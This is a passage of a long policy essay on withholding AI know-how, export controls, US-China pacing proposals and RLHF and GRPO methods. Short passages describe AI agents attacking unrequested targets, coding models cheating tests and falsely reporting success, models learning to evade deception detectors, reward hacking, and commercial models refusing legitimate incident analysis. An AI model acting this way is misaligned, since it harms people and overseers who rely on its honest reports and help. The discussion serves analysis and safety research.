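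The threat of Chinese countermeasures is also credible. In 2023 China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and in 2025 it did the same for several rare earths.

Beijing also presents itself as the more generous supplier. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities and help for poorer countries to build up their AI. But China restricts its own technology too. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its list of technologies that need an export licence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

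The Chinese government has since discussed going further. In July 2026, Potkin's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met leading technology firms to discuss limiting overseas access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that worries about American models such as Mythos had made officials more eager to protect Chinese ones.

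These accounts rest on anonymous sources and describe discussions, not a ban. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Even so, the talks are a change from early 2025, when Rhodium thought Beijing was unlikely to limit open-source releases any time soon. If the government does limit them, foreign users will keep the models they have already downloaded but may not get the next ones. There would then be less reason to fear that American restrictions give away the world market to free Chinese models, and those models would be a weaker alternative for countries that no longer trust Washington.

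### When withholding delays defenders more than rivals

Restriction can also delay defenders. Commey studies this with a mathematical model of a laboratory that has built an AI system useful for both attack and defence, such as one that finds flaws in software. The laboratory can keep the system under its control, give selected defenders access before releasing the weights, or release the weights immediately, with or without safeguards.

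Restricting access affects three groups differently. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or a well-funded competitor, can still get a similar system by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers have few such options. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and the smaller organisations may have no other way to get a comparable system.

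Commey assumes that if the laboratory withholds its system, adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant rate *a* and defenders at a constant rate *d*. The average wait is 1/*a* years for adversaries and 1/*d* years for defenders. In the baseline example, *a* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.70, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43.

Commey compares the groups by adding up the time each can expect to have a substitute, counting later years for less at a discount rate *r*. The total is *a* / (*r*(*a* + *r*)) for adversaries and *d* / (*r*(*d* + *r*)) for defenders, so withholding gives adversaries an advantage over defenders whenever *a* is greater than *d*. With *r* at 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90.

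Releasing the weights helps those who would otherwise still lack a substitute. After one year in this example, the chance of that is 39 per cent for an adversary and 50 per cent for a defender, so release adds more to defenders if the system is equally useful to both. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With *a* at 0.2 and *d* at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries.

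None of this shows that release is better overall. Release also helps opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have had almost nothing, and the laboratory cannot recall the weights if things go badly. Commey compared the policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for selected defenders in 31 per cent, continued control in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. Widening the range of assumptions raised the figure for continued control to 32 per cent, so these percentages mostly reflect the inputs and are not real-world probabilities.

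A case from July 2026 shows how controls can hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with frontier models from commercial providers. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran itself. One incident doesn't show how often such refusals happen, and these were safeguards on a commercial service rather than export controls. But if only the American models had been available, Hugging Face would have had to wait to finish its analysis.

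Commey's model also helps explain how restriction can protect incumbents. A laboratory that withholds its system keeps the subscription revenue and usage data whether or not the delay makes anyone safer, so it may withhold more than is good for society. Rhodium sees a commercial interest in OpenAI and Anthropic's lobbying for wider controls, since cheap open models threaten their prices. Companies that publish weights also have commercial interests. Meta, for example, could use free models to undercut its closed competitors, while other people would be harmed by any misuse.

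Supporters of denial can accept the mathematics but dispute the rates, which nobody has measured. Better security, measures against distillation and tighter chip controls would all lower *a*, and if they lowered it below *d*, withholding would delay adversaries more than defenders. Chip controls may slow the training of future substitutes, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

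The model also fits some restrictions better than others. A hospital or a small software company may need a strong AI system to defend itself, but it has little use for the method used to train that system. Keeping a training method secret therefore harms defenders much less than cutting off their access to the system, although it still hinders researchers who would have built on the method.

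## The case for slowing down and sharing safety knowledge

Some people worry more about losing control of the most advanced AI, whoever builds it, or about a few companies gaining too much power, than about a Chinese lead. These worries affect what they want to keep secret, and from whom. Someone who wants more time to make AI safe may still support limits on chip sales to China. Someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) would also stop American companies from developing the methods for it. Others would withhold methods that make models more capable but share those that prevent accidents.

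### Slowing down at the front

"Pacing" means slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. The best-known proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He gives two reasons for pacing. The first is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

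Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling powerful ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them.
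- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

This plan needs a lead, because a company that is barely ahead cannot slow down for long without being overtaken. Amodei therefore also wanted the US government to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese buyers and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had asked for much the same in its May paper on 2028, but this plan would use the lead to gain time for safety. American developers would gain no such time if they used the whole lead to build stronger models sooner.

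In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. But Amodei rejected a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also admitted that a company at the front speeds up the whole field, even if it uses its position to encourage safer practices.

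In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that claim is wrong, an extra year or two may not be enough.

### Would China catch up?

The obvious objection to slowing down is that China would keep going, which Elliot Leavy (2026) raises in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In their LessWrong post of 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer accept that catching up is the key question, but they think it should be judged by how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, not by the usual measure of how many months Chinese models are behind today.

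Their answer depends on where Chinese progress comes from. Home-grown capability comes from China's own compute, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, help from American models, and reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks that a computer can mark) bought from American suppliers.

An example with invented numbers shows why the split matters. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and both countries are improving at the same speed. If the United States then slows to half speed, the part of Chinese progress that derives from US work slows with it.

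| Where Chinese progress comes from | Chinese speed, compared with before | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All home-grown | 100% | 12 months |
| 40% US-derived | 80% | 20 months |
| 40% US-derived, and the US blocks half of that | 70% | 30 months |

In this example, protecting American models and chips gives American developers an extra ten months to go slowly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American companies would have less capable models.

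The example is probably too optimistic about the first few months. A Chinese developer that is six months behind still has six months of American improvements to copy, even if the Americans have stopped completely. Smuggled chips also keep working, and returning researchers keep their skills. However, a Chinese developer could not get ahead by copying alone, so the home-grown part of its progress matters most for whether pacing could let China take the lead.

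In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, and put more AI workers into its economy. It could therefore lose some months now and still move faster later.

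Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong: China might pool its compute while American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling looks manageable for now, because OpenAI alone probably used more compute at the end of 2025 than all Chinese companies owned. But Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, so this kind of pacing needs strict chip controls, and the risk from pooling depends on how well the new limits on remote access work.

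Beijing may also care less about reaching the frontier first than the objection assumes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China would accept being behind in compute and models for about ten years while its chip industry caught up, and would rely on its strength in applying AI. Smuggled chips and stolen American advances would keep it one or two years behind instead of four or five. If this is right, smuggling and theft affect the size of the gap more than modest American safety regulation does.

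In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he questions why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military dominance, which also depends on other things, such as factories, energy and alliances. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. The same question applies to an American lead. The time gained by leading is valuable only if developers learn to control their systems before using them to build stronger ones.

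### An agreement that binds everyone

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, don't think a lead would give anyone enough time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China agreed to pause, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They therefore want these two countries to lead a coalition that eventually covers the whole world.

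The treaty would require countries to ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and to approve and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, more than four times the limit. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

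Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of calculations. If better algorithms kept halving the compute needed every eight months, after two years a permitted training run could achieve as much as a run of nearly 8 × 10²⁴ calculations does today, almost twice what Kimi K2 Thinking needed. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms and research that would make the rules harder to enforce.

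Supporters of denial want to restrict know-how so that American companies can keep their discoveries from China and go on using them. Scher and colleagues instead want to stop anyone from making the discoveries, and they admit that their plan would give up the American lead.

The research restrictions are the hardest part to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ calculations. The treaty would let people keep twice that many chips without monitoring, and would require approval only at ten times that many calculations. Eight H100s running at a third of their rated speed could do 10²¹ calculations in less than a week. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of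 that size in the world.

Many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so a secret project would need more chips to find out which ones still worked, making it easier to detect. Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, too. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, an improvement in methods that now takes eight months would take between about 7 and 67 years. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it could be far too optimistic once AI systems do most of the research, because those systems can be copied and run in secret.

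Scher lists 28 measures for enforcing the restrictions. Governments could reward whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does by paying them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also lists stopping the spread of algorithms and data, but ranks it last among the measures against proliferation, below preventing the development and spread of AI systems that can do AI research. This makes sense, because a model that can do research needs chips to run on, whereas a method may fit in a few lines of text.

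Verification also conflicts with secrecy. An inspector who can tell whether a company is working on a banned method will probably learn about its permitted ones too, and Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive information could leak. An AI system could reduce this risk by reading the company's code and reporting only violations to the inspectors. But the inspectors would then have to trust that nobody had tricked the AI system and that it was not sabotaging the check.

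The treaty has little chance of adoption soon. Scher and colleagues say governments lack the political will for it, and Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable. The research by Scher and colleagues is still useful for less ambitious agreements, because any limit on speed that China and the United States both accept will need some of the same checks.

### Sharing what prevents accidents

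A government could instead share the knowledge that prevents accidents and withhold the knowledge that makes models stronger. Sharing would be partly self-interested, since an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou could also harm people in California. But many methods both prevent accidents and make models stronger, so the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate.

Suppose an American developer finds a way to detect deception by its models. Its researchers record the activity inside a model while it answers honestly and while it says things it has the information to recognise as false. They train a small program to tell the two patterns apart, then run it whenever the model is working. A Chinese developer with the same method could use it to detect and stop a model that was hiding what it was doing. This would make the model safer without making it more capable.

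But the Chinese developer could also use the detector in training. Coding models sometimes cheat on tests and report that their programs work. With a good detector, the developer could discard those attempts and reward only honest solutions, which would probably produce a stronger coding model. Knowing how to stop this cheating is one of the most valuable kinds of know-how such a developer can have. Training against the detector is also risky, because the model may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. If the American developer wanted the method to improve safety, it would therefore need to warn about this use, but doing so would also tell the Chinese developer that the detector can be used this way.

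The American developer could publish the general design and a set of test cases, and withhold its training data and the settings for its own models. That would slow a competitor down, but good engineers could work out much of the rest. Methods developed for safety can also have commercial uses. Researchers concerned with AI safety helped develop RLHF to make AI follow human wishes, for example, and it later made ChatGPT a successful product.

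Methods for protecting model weights are safer to share, because a competitor would learn almost nothing about training from them. Both countries benefit if criminals cannot steal the most dangerous models from either. However, Chinese hackers would learn from detailed advice how American companies protect their weights. Better security in China would also make it harder for American intelligence agencies to see what Chinese laboratories are building, and intelligence gathering is one of the main ways Scher proposes to detect secret projects.

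So far the US and Chinese governments have mostly agreed on things that don't reveal technical methods. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats that agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Either government could use such a hotline to report an escaped AI system without revealing how it was trained.

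Companies can share more safety knowledge than governments do. Amodei expects competitors to adopt safety methods once someone publishes them, and Chinese developers can read the same papers. Since publishing needs no export licence, a company has to judge for itself whether a safety method will also help its competitors build stronger models.

### Racing and distrust

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that racing makes both countries less safe. Abiri disputes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. People who hold this belief expect a lasting lead, faster innovation and better national security, and he thinks they are wrong on all three. The gap in measured performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country that drops its safety rules can permanently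 lose protection for the sake of a temporary lead. If both governments stopped evaluating models for dangerous abilities and screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, terrorists could find it easier to make biological weapons, and both countries would be exposed.

This is a strong argument against weakening safety rules at home, but it doesn't rule out chip controls, since a country can restrict exports and regulate its own developers at the same time. Amodei proposes doing both. Abiri's point about short leads is more of a problem for pacing, because if an American advantage disappears within months, American developers can safely slow down for only those months unless China slows down too.

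China may not want to cooperate on American terms. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei says pacing will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead. When a proposal promotes both safety and American advantage, officials in Beijing have reason to suspect that safety is a pretext. They may then distrust safety research they would otherwise have welcomed.

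Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should offer a mutual slowdown, threaten to throttle trade if China refuses, and be ready to carry out the threat. Chip controls could also give Washington leverage if it were willing to relax them in return for limits it could verify. But then it could not also promise, as Amodei does, to maintain export controls while it negotiates. The hotline suggests that small agreements are possible despite the distrust, but a slowdown would require much more of both countries.

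### Power in a few companies

Other critics worry more about who makes the decisions than about which country leads. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the AI industry should police itself. When Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing the race, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would benefit the leader most.

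Secrecy adds to this problem because, if only a few companies know how the strongest models work, academics, journalists and smaller companies cannot check whether those models are safe. National security also gives the companies a respectable reason to refuse questions. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher quoted by Stan, observed that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A government that depends on such a company for its lead over China may be reluctant to punish it.

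Amodei's embedded evaluators are a partial answer. They could let outsiders scrutinise training methods that the company keeps from the public, without giving those methods to competitors. His November proposal better answers Karpf's objection, because it would make evaluators a legal requirement instead of leaving them to the company's discretion. Much would still depend on who chose the evaluators, who paid them and what they could publish.

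Strict export rules could also limit this kind of scrutiny, because under an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, a foreign evaluator would need a licence too. Supporters of secrecy can reply that publishing everything would give the methods to every government and criminal group as well as to honest critics. That is a good reason to keep some methods confidential, but it doesn't justify letting the companies alone decide which ones.

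## How much of the know-how is secret, and how it spreads

The United States can withhold a training method only while Chinese developers don't know it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, is a useful test case because most of its history is public. OpenAI described the method in a paper but kept secret much of what a company needed to make it work well.

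### How RLHF works

Researchers first used RLHF in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explained how OpenAI had used it to turn GPT-3, which could continue any text but often ignored what the user wanted, into InstructGPT.

OpenAI first hired 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write good answers to prompts, such as a request for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.

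Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. For each pair of answers, the reward model's error, or loss, is

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the preferred answer two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss, so the reward model learns to predict which answers people like.

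In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model's weights to raise the scores. A model trained this way can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so OpenAI subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = *r*(answer) − β log(*p*(new) / *p*(start))

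Here *p*(new) and *p*(start) are the probabilities that the new and starting models would write that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the penalty is 4.6β.

The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They also preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. These comparisons measured how well the models did what users asked, so they don't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had used to pre-train GPT-3.

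### What the InstructGPT paper left out

Another laboratory could have followed these steps from the paper, but it would not have had OpenAI's prompts, most of which came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. To test how much the data mattered, Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on each of two large public collections of language tasks. They compared these two models and InstructGPT with a model trained only on the contractors' demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73 per cent of its comparisons, while the models trained on public data won 27 and 30 per cent. OpenAI had also lacked suitable prompts at first and had paid contractors to write some, and any company could have done the same.

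A lab working from the paper would also need its own experienced team of labellers. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a polite refusal should rank above a helpful answer with a small error, and then get 40 people to apply that decision consistently. The reward model learns from their rankings, including the mistakes.

The language model may also exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. For example, if labellers slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model will then pad its answers. Raising β limits the padding, but it also limits real improvement. Engineers find a good setting by running experiments and reading the answers, and the best setting for one model may not suit the next.

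Large-scale engineering was another obstacle. PPO normally needs four models at once: the model being trained, a copy of the starting model, the reward model, and a "value model" that predicts how well a partly written answer will turn out. Coordinating four very large models across many chips is hard, and a small programming error can spoil the result without stopping the run.

Other researchers published much of this within a year and a half. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., July 2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million human comparisons and trained its own models on them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Dou et al., July 2023), from a team led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains which details keep PPO stable. An export control on OpenAI's methods would not have stopped either paper.

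### Methods that Chinese developers have published

Chinese developers have since published their own improved versions of the method. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. PPO uses the value model to estimate the expected score, so that training can reward answers that score better than expected. But the value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute.

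GRPO gets the expected score more cheaply. The model answers the same question several times, and the average score of the group becomes the expected score. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, so training makes the reasoning in the two right answers more likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A developer therefore needs problems of the right difficulty, which the formula does not help it find.

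DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment in which a base model was rewarded for correct answers and a simple format, without any human demonstrations. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The paper also describes two approaches that had not worked for DeepSeek, a kind of result developers seldom publish: scoring each step of the reasoning, and searching through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves.

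DeepSeek did not publish its training data or code. In *DAPO* (2025), Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University described their attempt to get similar results. Using plain GRPO, they scored 30 points on the same competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same base model. They then made four changes, including leaving out problems that the model always or never solved. Their score rose to 50, and they published their code and data. The details DeepSeek left out therefore made a large difference, but other Chinese engineers had found a substitute within two months.

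### What American developers publish now

OpenAI became much more secretive a year after InstructGPT. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

American developers have recently become more open about how fast they are progressing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithmic measure OpenAI used had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. Anthropic's chief science officer then published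 his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

Competitors can learn from a loss curve that a large improvement is possible, but not how to get it. Knowing it is possible still has some value, because a team is more likely to persist with a difficult idea if it knows that someone else has succeeded.

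Anthropic is similarly much more open about overall measures of its research than about the details. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents and how the company divides its compute. But when the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

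Developers normally keep secret even how much compute they used to train a model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December that revealing this put the company at a competitive disadvantage but that the public interest now mattered more. He also said Anthropic believed it trained its models more efficiently than its rivals, although it could not see their data. If he is right, some valuable methods are secret even from other American developers.

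### What a secret is worth

Kaplan wrote in December that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than 24 times what Epoch AI estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that the largest models may have used more, because the claim covers only "most" models.

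This makes know-how more important, but chips still matter. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

Kaplan's data also show how much a developer can gain after pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same pre-training loss, but on Anthropic's index of overall ability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The difference must have come mostly from later training and from letting the model reason for longer. A competitor that obtained only the pre-training recipe would have missed this gain.

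Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to put a rough value on a secret. They combined the results of many tests into one capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The number *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

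At a sixfold yearly gain in compute efficiency, a Chinese developer whose methods are eight months behind an American developer's would need 6^(8/12), or about 3.3, times as much compute to train an equally good model. With a two-month gap, it would need 6^(2/12), or about 1.35, times as much. If the American developer used 10,000 H100s for a training run, the Chinese developer would need about 33,000 to match it in the same time with an eight-month gap.

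The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year, and the value of a secret depends on where in that range the true figure lies.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of two exclusive months | Value of eight exclusive months |
|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | 1× | 1× |
| 2.8× (the older estimate, for 2012–2023) | 1.2× | 2× |
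| 6× (central estimate) | 1.35× | 3.3× |
| 50× (top of the range) | 1.9× | 13.6× |

The example also assumes that the Chinese developer discovers none of the improvements itself. This is unlikely because, as Scher points out, many innovations take little compute to develop. If the Chinese developer made half of the eight months' progress on its own, the rest would be equivalent to only about 1.8 times as much compute.

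Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones, contrary to another assumption, that a better method helps equally at every scale. A developer with few chips would gain less from stealing a method that works best at large scale, and would also find it harder to discover, because a small experiment might suggest it was useless.

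The calculation covers only training compute, not experiments or serving customers. Ho and colleagues also left out models trained by distillation, so their estimate does not measure how much a follower can save by copying. Their data end in 2025, and the fall in OpenAI's pre-training loss suggests that methods may now be improving faster, although METR found no comparable jump in overall capability scores.

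*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, which makes entry cheaper for small developers, and a performance effect, which lets large developers build more capable models. Heim and Huang later applied both to DeepSeek. By that reasoning, a leak helps Chinese developers catch up with today's models but doesn't remove the American advantage in chips.

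Parrack puts that advantage at about ninefold. If American developers also had an eight-month lead in secret methods, it would grow to the equivalent of about thirtyfold for training. If Chinese developers had that lead instead, the American advantage would shrink to less than threefold. The United States therefore benefits when companies such as DeepSeek publish their methods.

### How know-how leaves a laboratory

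People carry know-how to new employers. Two of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors had left OpenAI by the time it came out, one of them for Anthropic. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that ban employees from joining a competitor. A method discovered at one company can therefore soon be in use at several, and a government that wants to keep it from China then has more companies to protect.

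Some senior researchers have moved to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's AI division. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. There is no public evidence that either took confidential files, but they could bring knowledge of which research directions were promising and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

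But China no longer depends on people trained in the United States. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), a Hoover Institution study by Zegart and Johnston, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. Even those who returned probably brought back general research skills more often than company secrets, because time at an American university is different from a job at OpenAI.

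Know-how also spreads through suppliers. A company that writes training tasks for several developers learns which skills each one is working on and how its models cheat, and may use that knowledge to build better tasks for its next customer. Suppliers can also be careless. Business Insider found in June 2025 that Scale AI, a large American data supplier, had left thousands of pages about projects for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Developers can share less with their suppliers, but a supplier needs to know what the model should learn to write a useful task.

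Theft is the most serious route because it can deliver a complete set of instructions. The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026. According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He started in May 2022, and Google did not discover his work for Chinese companies until late 2023. The files described chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. This information stays useful for much longer than a recipe for one model.

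Ding had permission to see much of what he took, so stronger defences against outside hackers would not have stopped him. But outsiders also get in. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum the year before and taken details of the company's technology from employees' conversations. OpenAI believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. A more capable intruder might have left no trace, so there has probably been more theft than the known cases show.

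### AI systems that do the research

AI developers increasingly use their own models to do research. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adds to its software, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month.

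Producing more code speeds up AI progress by a smaller proportion. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from earlier in 2026, estimated a speed-up of 1.6 times in engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall AI progress. In November METR attributed about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share is less than half, because Anthropic also had more compute for experiments.

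The best research models may be unavailable to outsiders. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Released Claude models had gained about 9.5 points between June and September. At that pace, the internal model was roughly two months ahead of the best released one.

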